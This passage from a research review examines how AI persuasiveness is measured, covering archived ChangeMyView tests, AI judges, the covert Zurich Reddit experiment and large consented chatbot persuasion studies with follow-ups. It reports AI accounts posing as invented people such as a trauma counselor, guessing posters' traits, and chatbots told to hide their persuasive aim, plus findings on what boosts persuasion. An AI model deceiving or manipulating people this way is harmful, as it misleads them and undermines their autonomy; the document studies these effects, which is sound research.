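On 15 April 2025, eleven days before the moderators told the forum about the Zurich experiment, OpenAI removed persuasion from the risks tracked under its Preparedness Framework. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) listed five criteria for tracking a risk, which should be plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either instantaneous or irremediable. OpenAI did not specify in the announcement which of these criteria persuasion failed to meet. It planned to handle persuasion through its rules for model behavior, limits on using its products for political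 campaigning and lobbying, and investigations of misuse. Shyam Krishna of the research institute RAND Europe told Fortune (2025) that OpenAI seemed to have stopped treating persuasion as a core risk, and that AI's persuasive abilities in politics were still contested.

The subject returned as "harmful manipulation" in OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company wrote to meet legal requirements in California and the European Union. The framework lists it as one of four systemic risks. It sets detailed risk levels for two of the others and provisional ones for loss of control, but none for manipulation. OpenAI calls its approach to manipulation "exploratory" and argues that monitoring after release may suit this risk better than testing models beforehand.

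There is a reasonable case for that, because a rating of one reply to one post reveals little about an influence campaign, which depends on accounts, timing and money as much as on prose. But a company can only monitor the use of its own products. It can't see how people use a downloadable model on their own computers, so a test before release is the only one the developer will get to run.

### The missing answer of the original poster

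Tests on archives treat deltas as ground truth, the answers that a test counts as correct. The archive contains the poster's actual response to each old human reply, but the poster wrote years ago and never saw the new AI replies, so OpenAI had evaluators guess how the poster would have responded.

Hidey and McKeown asked paid annotators to pick which of two replies had won a delta in each of 200 discussions. The annotators had to spend at least five minutes on each discussion and justify every answer in at least 20 words. Their majority vote was right 54.84% of the time, barely better than chance, while the neural network was right 72% of the time on the same discussions. When the annotators judged each reply separately, they were right 57% of the time.

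The 54.84% is hard to reconcile with the paper's breakdown by topic, in which the annotators did much better on the pairs. They scored 76.3% on posts about government, for example, and the categories together imply around 69% overall. Even at 69%, they would have got almost a third of the pairs wrong.

These errors would matter less if they were random, because a test with thousands of ratings could still detect a real difference between two groups of replies. But they would also shrink that difference. If evaluators agreed with posters on 55% of pairs, whatever the pair, they would prefer the AI reply only 55% of the time even if every poster preferred it. OpenAI's evaluators preferred it far more often than that. Perhaps the gap between AI and human replies is much wider, and easier to see, than the gap within Tan and colleagues' matched pairs. Or perhaps the evaluators rewarded qualities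 such as fluency and neat structure, which don't necessarily change anyone's mind. The Zurich deltas are some evidence for the first explanation, since real posters also preferred the AI replies, though deleted threads and a self-selected comparison group weaken that evidence too.

Evaluators also have less at stake than the original poster. They may not hold the view under attack, have not defended it in public and can give a 5 without admitting a mistake. Of the five parts of realism, an archived test keeps some of the setting, because it uses the topics and wording of real posts. It loses the audience, and it measures an opinion about a text instead of a change of mind. It also captures nothing that the covert test gained from unaware participants. The main advantage of the Zurich replies over an archive was that they could get a response from the poster, but a poster who had agreed to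 take part in a study could also provide one.

### What a missing delta means

Deltas are rare. *ARGUS* (2026), a study of storytelling in arguments, counted 11,643 in Tan and colleagues' collection, or 0.57 per post and about one per hundred comments. Even in threads with at least ten replies from challengers and one from the poster, about 70% of posters never awarded a delta.

A random human reply is therefore a weak baseline. Many replies are one-line remarks or questions, and a model that always writes a few careful paragraphs will beat them without being especially persuasive. OpenAI's phrase "existing persuasive human responses" could mean only replies that had won deltas, which would be a much harder test than the one in Zurich, or it could mean any replies written to persuade, most of which would have failed. How to interpret the percentile depends on which replies OpenAI used.

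A poster also chooses among all the replies in the thread. An AI reply at the 85th percentile has about a 20% chance (0.85^10) of beating ten independent human replies. To test whether an AI would have the best argument in the thread, a researcher could have evaluators compare its reply with the one that won the delta. This would be a better test than comparing it with a randomly chosen reply, although the evaluators would still be standing in for the poster.

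A reply may have been persuasive even if it earned no delta. Tan and colleagues found that in threads with at least ten challengers, the first two were three times as likely to win a delta as the tenth. This was also true of first-time commenters, so experienced users replying early do not explain it. By the time the tenth challenger arrives, the poster may have stopped reading or already given credit for the same point. Posters who awarded any deltas gave only 1.5 on average. The effect of timing on the matched pairs seems small, though, because a model given only the order of arrival chose the winner just 54.3% of the time.

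*Change My View?* (2026) separates deltas into full reversals, modifications of the view, and concessions, in which the poster grants a good point but keeps the view. A benchmark that counts deltas treats all three the same. Posters also award deltas in public and must explain them, so some may give one to be gracious or to end a long argument, while others may be too proud to give one. An anonymous evaluator has none of these motives, but it is unclear whether that makes the evaluator's ratings more honest or merely different.

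Archived tests also measure conversation poorly. A poster cannot object to a reply they never saw, so OpenAI's evaluators scored a single message. On the forum, a challenger who exchanged a few comments with the poster did better than one who stopped after the first, but after five rounds the chance of a delta was close to zero.

### Newer benchmarks and AI judges

Researchers continued to use the archives in 2025 and 2026, mostly to test whether software can analyze or predict human arguments. *ArgCMV* (2025) uses threads to test how well models summarize the main points of a debate. *Detecting Winning Arguments with Large Language Models and Persuasion Strategies* (2026) tests whether the persuasion strategies in a reply help identify the winners. *Have You Been Convinced?* (2026) applies a formal reasoning system to 500 threads, half of them with deltas. It cuts long threads without a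 delta at the 500th sentence because they have no obvious end.

The most relevant of these studies uses AI models as judges, which would make archived tests almost free. *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?* (Chen, Chen and Li, 2026) took 3,016 pairs of replies from Tan and colleagues' collection. One reply in each pair had won a delta without further discussion, and the other had not. Eight models, playing the original poster, read each reply separately and decided whether it had changed their view.

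Chen and colleagues measured agreement with the real posters by Cohen's kappa, which corrects for lucky guesses:

*κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) ÷ (1 − agreement expected by chance)*

Half of the replies had won, so chance would produce 50% agreement. The best model, GPT-5.5, was right in 58.9% of cases, a kappa of 0.178 (0.089 ÷ 0.5). The worst, GPT-4o-mini, had a kappa of 0.079. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite accepted too many replies, about 84% of the winning ones and 75% of the losing ones, while GLM-4.7 accepted too few, 38% and 27%.

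Much of what Chen and colleagues present as a gap between AI and humans may be a gap between the original poster and everyone else. The models agreed with the posters between 54% and 59% of the time, and Hidey and McKeown's human annotators did so 57% of the time on a similar task. This suggests that an AI judge predicts deltas about as badly as a human stranger does, though the comparison is approximate because the two studies used different selections of threads and the annotators saw all of a challenger's comments.

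AI judges add a further problem, because the eight models agreed with one another considerably more than any of them agreed with the posters. For instance, posters rewarded replies that introduced new content, whereas the models favored replies that stayed close to the original post. The models also gave less weight to emotional appeals than the posters did. Averaging the judgments of several models would therefore not remove the bias they share.

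People wrote all the replies in this experiment, so it does not test whether AI judges favor AI-written text. The shared tastes make that a reasonable worry. Human evaluators, whom OpenAI used, avoid it. The Zurich team let a model choose the best of 16 drafts, but real posters decided which replies won deltas. If the model had odd tastes, the team probably posted worse drafts than it could have.

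### Threads the models may have read

A model may have seen an archived thread during training, including the poster's explanation of what changed their mind. It could then repeat the winning argument or an improved version of it. OpenAI trained o1 partly on public web data, which may well include one of Reddit's best-known forums. OpenAI does not mention any check for posts the models had already seen in its description of the test.

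Memorization probably doesn't explain most of the scores. GPT-3.5 presumably learned from much of the same web and scored about the same as the human replies. But newer models can retain more, so memorization could still help them.

Using only threads newer than the training data ensures that the models haven't read them, but those threads may contain AI-written replies posing as human ones. Any collection that covers the winter of 2024–25 will include the Zurich team's comments, some with deltas, unless somebody removes them. *I understand your perspective* (2026), a study of how AI arguments differ from human ones, uses Tan and colleagues' collection because it was written before 2016, so no language model can have contributed. Researchers can hardly find threads that are certainly human-written and that the models have certainly not read. They could test the models on both older and newer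 threads and see whether the ranking changes.

### The comments from the Zurich experiment

The Zurich comments are now an archive that researchers can study without repeating the experiment. Jaidka and Ahmed used a language model, Llama 3.3, to label the tactics in each of the comments that the moderators released.

According to these labels, 43% of the comments claimed an identity, such as a profession, a nationality or an experience of trauma. About 65% appealed to personal experience, which a language model does not have, and 75% cited outside sources such as laws or research. About 93% disagreed with or corrected the poster, and 73% also conceded something. Hundreds of comments were written as a made-up person, so the invented trauma counselor that the moderators singled out was an extreme case of a common tactic.

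Some of the other results are less secure. Jaidka and Ahmed counted 46% of comments as targeting identity, but this may overstate the amount of profiling, since their published examples include comments that mention teenagers or American tourists only because the thread was about them. The paper also names confirmation bias as one of the most common mental shortcuts that the comments exploited, but its table puts it fifth of eight, at 24%. Two people checked the model's labels for these shortcuts and agreed with the model about 95% of the time. However, correcting a model's answers tends to produce more agreement than labeling comments from scratch, and the researchers call these accuracy figures an upper bound.

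The comparison with human writers is indirect because Jaidka and Ahmed relied on earlier studies of the forum, which found that most human comments made no claim to authority and that agreement was about as common as disagreement. They recommend comparing the AI comments with human ones from the same threads but have not yet done so.

The archive leaves out the model and condition behind each comment, so it can't show whether personalized replies contained more invented identities than generic ones, or whether the model trained on winning comments argued differently. Jaidka and Ahmed also analyzed only the text, so their study doesn't show whether any tactic won more deltas.

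They report that publicly known totals ranged from 6 to 12 deltas per account. If all 33 accounts fell in that range, they would have earned at least 198 deltas, but the researchers claimed only 137. The totals would be consistent if about a dozen accounts earned nearly all the deltas, perhaps the 13 of the team's 34 accounts that escaped Reddit's shadowban. If this inference is right, much of the archive consists of comments that few posters ever saw, and a study linking tactics to deltas would have to exclude them.

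Researchers could still use the archive to check offline ratings against live results, without deceiving anyone again. Evaluators could rate the comments that posters probably saw, the way OpenAI's evaluators did, and researchers could look up which of those comments won deltas wherever the threads survive. If the highly rated comments won more often, archived tests would be considerably more credible for AI text.

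### Consent to the reuse of public posts

The people in these archives did not agree to be research subjects either. They posted publicly under pseudonyms, and most of them probably never imagined that AI companies would use their posts as test material. But unlike in the Zurich experiment, the researchers don't send them arguments, lie to them or try to change their minds. The forum's moderators accepted that difference when they cited OpenAI's test as the better approach, though they were discussing only that one use and could not consent for everyone who had posted.

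Using archived posts still carries privacy risks. People on ChangeMyView discuss abuse, religion and their own prejudices, and anyone can find the account behind a quoted sentence by pasting it into a search engine. *Have You Been Convinced?* replaced usernames with pseudonyms and did not profile users. These steps protect people reasonably well as long as researchers publish their results and not the posts.

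Jaidka and Ahmed's study was exempt from ethics review on the grounds that it analyzed public, non-human posts without identifiable information about people. AI did write the comments, but every comment answers a real person, some quote that person's words, and those from the personalized condition drew on guesses about the poster's ethnicity, age and politics. The posters did not consent to the covert experiment that produced these texts, and a public archive keeps that information available. The case for using the archive anyway is that the harm has already happened and the comments are the best evidence of what the experiment involved, which the posters themselves have an interest in knowing.

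Deleted posts are the hardest case because the people who wrote them chose to remove them. Tan and colleagues left out threads whose original poster had deleted their account before the data was collected, because they could no longer tell which deltas came from that person. *I understand your perspective* removed very short entries and those with missing or deleted text, which reduced the collection from 20,626 posts to 20,151. Both steps were meant to clean the data, and neither helps someone who deleted a post in 2017, since the copy from 2015 still contains it.

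Researchers could respect later deletions by checking each post against the live site before using it, and by distributing lists of links instead of the text. The collection would be smaller and would shrink every year, so two teams testing on the same archive would have different data. It would also have the Zurich study's problem with deleted threads, since the remaining ones may give a skewed picture of persuasion. These are minor problems for a test like OpenAI's, which only needs a supply of real opinions to argue against. They matter more for studies of who wins and why, which would do better to ask people for permission to keep their posts.

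## Persuasion experiments with informed participants

An AI can't persuade anyone on an archived thread, so experiments with informed participants recruit people for it to argue with. These experiments provide most of the evidence on AI persuasion, and the largest have tens of thousands of participants.

### The standard conversation experiment

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI*, used a design that many other studies share with small changes:

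1. **Recruitment.** UK adults signed up through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research.
2. **Screening and consent.** Participants passed a short writing test and read a consent form, which explained that the study might involve a conversation with an AI model.
3. **First rating.** Each participant got one political issue, rated their agreement with three statements about it from 0 to 100, and explained their view in their own words.
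4. **Random assignment.** Software decided by chance who would talk to a persuasive chatbot, and which model and strategy it would use. The control group had no persuasive conversation; other studies often give it a neutral one.
5. **Conversation.** Participants exchanged between two and ten rounds of messages with the chatbot. After two they could stop without losing their fee.
6. **Second rating.** They answered the same three questions again.
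7. **Debriefing.** The researchers explained the study.

The effect is the gap between the two groups' second ratings, with a correction for any gap that already existed in the first:

*effect = (persuasive group's second rating − control group's second rating) − b × (persuasive group's first rating − control group's first rating)*

All the ratings are group averages. The researchers use the data to estimate *b*, the number of points the second rating tends to rise for each extra point on the first.

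Suppose 1,000 people rate their support for a four-day working week. By chance, the 500 assigned to the persuasive chatbot average 46 and the others 44. Afterwards the averages are 56 and 45. If *b* is 0.9, the effect is (56 − 45) − 0.9 × (46 − 44), or 9.2 points. Adjusting for the first rating also shrinks the margin of error, from about ±3.7 points to about ±1.6 if answers have a standard deviation of 30 points and the two ratings correlate at 0.9.

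A control group does not remove demand effects, because only the people in the persuasive chat learn which answer their partner is arguing for. This matters less when researchers compare two persuasive chats that argue for the same answer, since politeness should inflate both measured effects about equally.

Between 1.7% and 3.5% of participants dropped out after random assignment, depending on the experiment. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues repeated the analysis assuming the chat had no effect on these people, and the main results held.

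### The Zurich team's questions, asked with consent

These experiments ran from December 2024 to May 2025, overlapping for some months with the Zurich team's posts on Reddit. The participants were Prolific users who knew they were arguing with chatbots. The data include 76,977 responses from 42,357 people and cover 19 models and 707 political issues. Some of the conditions closely resemble the Zurich team's.

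The covert Zurich study left open whether personalized replies persuaded people more than generic ones. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues gave some of their models the participant's first rating and explanation, and in later experiments also facts such as age and party. Personalization added 0.43 percentage points (confidence interval 0.22 to 0.64) to an effect of about 8.5 points, a gain too small for the Zurich study to have detected. The comparison isn't exact, because these participants supplied the details themselves, while the Zurich team had a model guess them from people's posting history. Covert guesses might work differently, though there is no obvious reason they would work much better.

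Training on winning arguments did not improve the Zurich team's replies in their covert study. In a study with consenting participants, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues trained models on about 9,000 of their most persuasive conversations. This increased persuasion by 0.26 percentage points, which is indistinguishable from zero. Training models to copy successful arguments seems to be a poor way to produce new ones.

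Choosing among drafts worked better. The researchers trained a second model on 56,283 conversations to predict how far each reply would move the participant, then had it pick the best of at least 12 candidates at every turn. This raised the effect of open-weight models by 2.3 pp from a baseline of 7.3 pp, but that of commercial models by only about 0.6 pp. The Zurich team's tournament among 16 drafts may have helped in the same way.

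Bigger models were also more persuasive, by about 1.6 pp for each tenfold increase in the computing power used to train them. Later training could matter more, since two versions of GPT-4o, presumably the same size, differed by 3.5 pp. The researchers estimated that the most persuasive combination of model, training and instructions would shift opinion by 15.9 pp on average, and by 26.1 pp among people who initially disagreed.

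### Whether facts do the persuading

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues randomly assigned the models one of eight strategies, including storytelling, appeals to moral values and listening before arguing. Telling the models to supply facts and evidence worked best, at 10.6 percentage points, compared with 8.3 when they were told only to be as persuasive as possible. Across strategies, each additional checkable claim was associated with about 0.3 percentage points more persuasion.

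Under the information instruction, 62% of the newer GPT-4o's claims were accurate, compared with 78% under the other instructions. But the false claims don't seem to be what persuaded people. When the researchers told one model to make things up, its claims became slightly less accurate and it became no more persuasive.

In *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025) told some chatbots not to use facts. During the 2025 Canadian election campaign, a chatbot arguing for the Conservative leader Pierre Poilievre raised the share of participants who would vote for him by 7.2 percentage points when it could use facts and by 2.5 when it could not. The ban on facts made no clear difference to vote choice when the chatbot argued for his Liberal opponent, Mark Carney, or in a parallel experiment on the Polish presidential election.

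Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, reused the information instruction from Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues and found no overall advantage. The instruction raised Claude Sonnet 4.5's effect from 17.4 to 20.3 percentage points but cut GPT-5's from 20.4 to 11.0. Chen and colleagues suggest that forbidding a model to use facts may damage its arguments in other ways. If so, experiments like the Canadian one would exaggerate the importance of facts.

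They also had an AI model rate 4,790 conversations for ten persuasive techniques. Urging the participant to act, for instance by calling a representative, was associated with the largest shifts in opinion, while citing sources and numbers was associated with almost none. But a chatbot is more likely to suggest calling a representative once the participant has begun to agree, so the technique may be a result of persuasion rather than a cause. Researchers would have to assign techniques at random to tell which it is.

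### Chatbots against advertisements and skilled people

With recruited participants, researchers can choose the human competition and assign people to it at random.

Chen, Kalla and Le compared chatbots with campaign advertisements. In August 2025 they assigned 12,988 Americans to either immigration or the minimum wage. On immigration, participants watched an unrelated video, watched a 43-second advertisement for letting illegal immigrants pay in-state college tuition, or discussed the policy with a chatbot. The advertisement raised the share who supported the policy by 13.5 percentage points, and the four chatbots raised it by 20.3 points on average. On the minimum wage, a technical fault replaced the advertisement with a blank page, so the researchers took an estimate of the advertisement's effect from an earlier experiment and reweighted it to match the new participants. The resulting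 estimate was 5.9 points for the advertisement, compared with 13.6 points for the chatbots.

A second experiment, in November 2025, tested newer models on 6,157 people. The models always argued against the participant's own view. Claude Sonnet 4.5 moved opinion most (18.7 percentage points), followed by GPT-5 (15.6), Gemini 3 (14.7) and Grok 4 (11.8). The two experiments covered seven models in all, and the Claude models came first in both.

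These comparisons test the format as much as the persuader. A participant spent under a minute with the advertisement and typically read more than 600 words from the chatbot. The results are useful to a campaign choosing between the two, but they don't show that the AI argued better than a person would have in the same conversation.

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, made that comparison across four experiments and 18,978 conversations. Software matched each participant live with an AI model or a human persuader, without revealing which. Three of the experiments covered ten UK policies that the debaters had picked as the ones they could argue best. Effects are relative to a neutral chat with an AI.

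| Persuader | Number | Preparation and pay | Effect (pp) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random Prolific workers | 132 | None; £12 an hour | 4.7 |
| Best performers from a tournament of 1,154 workers | 87 | About 13 earlier conversations; £24 an hour and prizes | 7.2 |
| Professional fundraising canvassers | 19 | A week's notice; £140 an hour and prizes | 6.9 |
| Elite competitive debaters | 56 | About 8 paid hours of research; £30 an hour and prizes | 8.3 |
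| 43 of the same debaters after coaching | 43 | About 8 more hours, with the AI as a practice partner | 9.7 |
| AI models | 6 | Told to argue with information | about 13 |

Top prizes were £1,000. The coaching let debaters argue with the AI, read its instructions, see how far each of their past conversations had moved the participant, and look up what the AI would have written in their place. They then wrote longer messages with more facts, but their improvement was small enough that it could have been chance. When the researchers estimated each persuader's effect separately, even the best persuader's was about 4 percentage points below the AI average.

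In one condition, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues slowed the AI down. In the first experiment, debaters had taken about 95 seconds to write a reply of 54 words, while the models produced 294 words in under a second. The constrained AI had to wait about 92 seconds and keep to about the debaters' length. Models follow instructions about length only loosely, so the researchers corrected the instruction every day:

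*today's target = (E − p × M) ÷ (1 − p)*

Here *E* is the length to match, *M* is the model's average length so far and *p* is the share of conversations already collected. If the model has averaged 60 words over the first 40% of conversations and the length to match is 51 words, the new target is (51 − 0.4 × 60) ÷ 0.6 = 45 words. The model's final average was 55 words.

Under these limits, the AI's lead over the coached debaters fell from 4.1 pp to zero. The number of checkable claims per conversation fell from about 37 to 12, and participants rated the arguments weaker and said they had learned less. The researchers conclude that the AI's advantage comes from the volume of information it can deliver. They limited speed and length together, so the separate effect of each is unknown. The chat also blocked pasting and kept people from typing while they waited for an answer, which probably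 handicapped the human persuaders compared with a canvasser who has prepared text at hand.

The result also limits what we can infer about a forum from a live chat. Readers on ChangeMyView don't see how long a reply took to write, and a human commenter can spend an hour on one, so speed can't explain the deltas the Zurich accounts earned. Length might, since longer replies earn deltas more often there, but people can write long replies too.

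### Votes, petitions and donations

Moving a slider commits participants to nothing, and asking how they would vote is a small step toward a more consequential measure. In experiments on the 2024 American presidential election and the 2025 elections in Canada and Poland, Lin and colleagues compared persuasive chats for the two leading candidates and asked participants whom they would vote for if the election were held that day.

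| Election | Candidate | Gain in share of participants choosing the candidate (pp) |
|---|---|---|
| United States, 2024 | Kamala Harris | 3.1 |
| United States, 2024 | Donald Trump | 2.2 |
| Canada, 2025 | Mark Carney | 8.4 |
| Canada, 2025 | Pierre Poilievre | 9.8 |
| Poland, 2025 | Rafał Trzaskowski | 9.5 |
| Poland, 2025 | Karol Nawrocki | 6.3 |

Each figure is the difference between people who heard the case for a candidate and people who heard the case for the opponent. This makes it larger than the effect of one chat compared with a neutral one, so it isn't directly comparable with the other studies' numbers. Measured from before the chat to after it, the American gains were 2.1 percentage points for Harris and 1.4 for Trump. The smaller American effects are plausible, since most people probably already had an opinion on Trump.

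People do not always do what they say they intend to do. In *Artificial Intelligence Can Persuade People to Take Political Actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) asked participants to sign real petitions on subjects from nuclear disarmament to the welfare of pigs. Those who agreed had to go to a separate page, enter their name and email address, accept updates from the organization and click to sign. The researchers counted only people who completed these steps, and did not store their names.

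The two experiments collected 17,950 responses from 14,779 people. Compared with a neutral chat, a persuasive one raised the share of people who signed a petition by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 in the second. In the first, participants also gave an extra 5% or so of their study bonus to the organization behind the petition. Both outcomes are actions that required a small sacrifice, and the participants had agreed to be in a study.

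The chats' effects on support for the petition were only weakly correlated with their effects on signing it, at 0.05 across the 15 conditions of the first experiment and 0.18 across the eight strategies of the second. The information strategy was among the best at changing opinions but the worst at getting signatures. It raised signing by 16.2 percentage points, compared with 23.7 for a mixture of all the strategies. The chats changed opinions mostly among people who had not supported the petition, and got signatures mostly from people who already did.

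That is a reason not to treat a change of opinion as a forecast of behavior, but the correlations are weak evidence. With eight data points, a correlation of 0.18 is compatible with a true value anywhere from about −0.6 to 0.8. The strategies also differed little in the signatures they obtained, so there was little variation for anything to correlate with. The contrast between the information strategy and the others is more convincing because it appeared in both experiments.

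In the fourth experiment by Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, participants talked to Claude Opus 4.6, to one of 18 canvassers, or to an AI about a neutral subject, and then chose how much of a £1 bonus to donate to Save the Children. The canvassers came from a firm that had raised more than £800,000 for the charity. The canvassers increased the average donation by 6.6 pence, and Claude increased it by 21.3 pence. Giving away part of an unexpected pound is easier than setting up the monthly payment a fundraiser presumably wants, so the gap might be different for larger sums.

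The petitions raise an ethical problem that a rating scale does not, because participants were debriefed only after they had signed and their names and email addresses had gone to a campaign. People could see on the signing page what they were agreeing to, but their consent to the study covers this disclosure only if the consent form made clear that an outside organization might receive their personal details.

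### What participants knew about their partner and its aim

All of these studies recruited people who knew they were taking part in research, but they differed in what else they told participants. Lin and colleagues disclosed the most. A referee noted in the published peer review file for *Persuading Voters using Human-AI Dialogues*, an early draft of their paper, that participants knew their partner was an AI. Nature Asia (2025) adds that participants knew it would try to persuade them, and warns that the effects might therefore not carry over to real politics.

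In the experiments by Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, participants knew they might talk to an AI, but the information instruction required the model to hide its persuasive aim. Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues gave all their persuasive chatbots a similar instruction. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues did not tell participants whether their partner was a person or a machine, a form of partial blinding.

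Chen, Kalla and Le come closest to comparing chatbots that hide their persuasive aim with chatbots that may reveal it. Their information instruction forbade the chatbot to reveal its aim, and their plain instruction did not. In one published conversation, the chatbot introduced itself as "an AI designed to discuss and persuade on important policy issues." The two instructions worked about equally well on average, at 14.0 and 13.7 pp on the minimum wage in the second experiment, and 15.8 and 18.4 pp on immigration. If an open aim ruined persuasion, the plain instruction should have done clearly worse. But the instructions also asked for different styles of argument, and nobody randomly assigned disclosure alone, so this is only weak evidence.

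The Canadian and Polish results are stronger evidence that people can know what a chatbot is for and still change their minds. They don't rule out that a disguised chatbot would have been more persuasive.

### Paid attention, assigned exposure and survey panels

Of the five parts of realism, informed experiments do best on outcomes, since researchers can ask about a vote or measure a donation. They are least realistic in exposure, because researchers recruit people to encounter the argument and pay them for their time.

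The median conversation in the first three experiments by Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues lasted 14 minutes, and few people would spend that long on a stranger's political message. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues point out that their participants averaged seven rounds when two would have earned the fee, which suggests real interest but might also reflect a sense of obligation. Both groups doubt that such conversations are common outside paid surveys, and how common they are matters more for real influence than a few points of persuasiveness. If a chat moves the people who have it by 10 pp but only 1% of people would choose to have it, opinion in the whole population moves by 0.1 pp.

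Participants also come from online panels, which people choose to join. The referee on the early draft worried that people willing to spend several minutes with a chatbot may be more open to its arguments than voters in general. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues reweighted their sample to match the UK census on age, sex and education and got practically the same results, but the census doesn't record willingness to take part, so weighting can't correct for it. In the study of expert persuaders, the AI's advantage held in 45 of the 49 subgroups examined, which makes it less likely that the ranking depends on who signed up, though the size of the effects still might.

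Ordinary chat experiments also lack the setting of a public thread. A private chat has no audience, no rival commenters and no reputation at stake, so these experiments provide little evidence of how persuasive an AI reply would be there.

### Variation between issues and studies

Meta-analysis can show whether results differ by more than luck would produce. Chen, Kalla and Le originally planned to pool their results with a fixed-effect method, which assumes that a model has one true effect and that every difference between issues is chance. They switched to a random-effects method, which lets the true effect vary and weights each result by

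*weight = 1 ÷ (variance between the true effects + variance of the individual estimate)*

If the true effects vary a lot, the pooled average becomes less certain, however many people took part. For Claude Sonnet 4.5 on the minimum wage, the average was 16.7 pp with a standard error (the typical size of the estimate's chance error) of 1.4. On immigration it was 19.3 pp with a standard error of 12.1, because that average pools two very different results and is far from both. Working backward from the published figures, the model moved about 31% of the opponents of in-state tuition toward support, but only about 7% of its supporters toward opposition.

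The models' ranking was much more consistent than the size of their effects. Claude Sonnet 4.5 ranked first and Grok 4 last on both issues. Chen, Kalla and Le can't explain why arguments for the liberal side worked better. The models might have made that case more skillfully, or conservatives on Prolific might have been easier to persuade.

Huang and Wang's 2023 meta-analysis, which Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues cite, found that early AI systems were on average no more persuasive than people. In the later experiments, frontier models were more persuasive than every group of people, so an average across old and new studies mostly describes systems that nobody would now use.

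Findings also differ on whether a conversation persuades people more than a single message. Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025), in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, found that interactive and tailored messages were not clearly more persuasive than a generic one. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues found that a conversation with GPT-4o was 2.9 percentage points more persuasive than a 200-word message from the same model, and that the gap for GPT-4.5 was 3.6 points. A small study can easily miss a gap of that size.

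## Measuring whether the change of mind lasts

Most of the effects described so far were measured within minutes of the last message. A shift that fades within days could still get someone to sign something immediately, but it would be of little use to a campaign with an election two months away. To find out how long a shift lasts, researchers have to ask the same people again later.

Measuring whether a change of mind lasts is much easier when people know they are in a study. Researchers who recruit through a panel such as Prolific can invite the same people back, including the control group, and pay them for a second survey. The Zurich team could only record the moment when a poster awarded a delta, and a poster whose old view returned a month later had no reason to announce it. Asking posters directly would have revealed the experiment, and asking from another fake account would have deceived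 them again. The team could have searched people's later comments for the same topic, but few people return to an argument in public, and those who do probably care about it more than the rest. Even with later answers from every poster, the team would have had no control group.

A change of mind marked by a delta might last longer than a shift on a rating scale, since the poster has explained it in public and may want to appear consistent. It might also fade faster, if many posters award deltas out of courtesy. Researchers could find out by surveying posters again later with their prior agreement, which they can't get in a covert study.

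### How a follow-up works

After a chosen interval, researchers invite everyone who finished the experiment, whichever group they were in, and repeat the original questions. They compare the groups again and divide the new effect by the old one:

*retained share = effect at the follow-up ÷ effect on the first day*

Suppose support for rent control averages 45 in both groups at the start. After the chats, the persuaded group averages 56 and the control group 46, an effect of 10 points. A month later the averages are 53 and 49, perhaps because rents have been in the news. The effect is now 4 points, so the retained share is 40%. Someone who looked only at the persuaded group would see a gain of 11 points shrink to 8 and conclude that 73% of it had lasted.

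The first-day effect and the later effect should also be measured in the same people. If the people who return were the most persuadable on the first day, dividing their later effect by everyone's first-day effect makes persuasion look more durable than it is. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues avoided this by recalculating the first-day effect using only the conversations they could follow up.

### Results from one week to ten months

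The studies with the shortest follow-ups cover different subjects. In *Synthetic Contact with AI Reduces Cross-Partisan Animosity* (2026), Democrats spent five minutes with a chatbot that discussed how Republicans think about environmental policy. In *General Intellectual Humility Is Malleable Through AI-Mediated Reflective Dialogue* (2026), a chatbot tried to make people readier to accept that they might be wrong by encouraging them to reflect. *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026) tested a chatbot that tried to shift moral judgments. In *AI Weakens, But Does Not Strengthen, Political Attitudes*, GPT-4 tried to make people more or less sure of their views on issues such as housing and immigration.

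Most of the political studies waited about a month before surveying participants again. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues re-surveyed people who had discussed UK issues with GPT-4o. Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, asked again about benefits for undocumented immigrants, and Walter (2025), in *Using AI Persuasion to Reduce Political Polarization*, asked again about American support for Ukraine. Lin and colleagues re-surveyed the Americans who had talked to chatbots about Trump and Harris. Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters* describes the later effects as weaker but still evident, and *AI chatbots can persuade voters*, a commentary on the experiments, reports that about a third of the effect remained.

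Two teams followed their participants for longer. In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024) followed conspiracy theory believers for two months. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues re-contacted their participants in September 2026, up to ten months after the conversation.

| Interval | Study | What participants rated | Retained share |
|---|---|---|---|
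| 1 week | *Synthetic Contact with AI Reduces Cross-Partisan Animosity* | Warmth toward the other party | Small |
| 2 weeks | *General Intellectual Humility Is Malleable Through AI-Mediated Reflective Dialogue* | Their own intellectual humility | 102% |
| 2 weeks | *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* | Moral judgments | About 120% |
| Up to 3 weeks | *AI Weakens, But Does Not Strengthen, Political Attitudes* | Confidence in political views | Effect still detectable |
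| 1 month | Lin and colleagues | Presidential candidates | About a third |
| 1 month | Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues | UK political issues | 36% to 42% |
| 29 days on average | Walter | Support for Ukraine | Effect still detectable |
| 5 weeks | Chen, Kalla and colleagues | Benefits for undocumented immigrants | 57% |
| 2 months | Costello and colleagues | A conspiracy theory they believed | Nearly all |
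| 5 to 10 months | Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues | UK policies | 14% |

The two studies that found no loss after two weeks were too imprecise to rule out a large one. The humility experiment had 400 participants, and the first effect was 0.187 points on its scale. The margin of error on the change between the first and later effects was about ±0.09, so the effect could have shrunk by nearly half. The study of moral judgments compared only about 50 people's responses. Its first effect was 0.107 on an index of how far people moved in the chatbot's direction, and its later effect was 0.128. Based on a calculation from the published test, the true later effect could be anywhere from almost zero to more than twice the first one.

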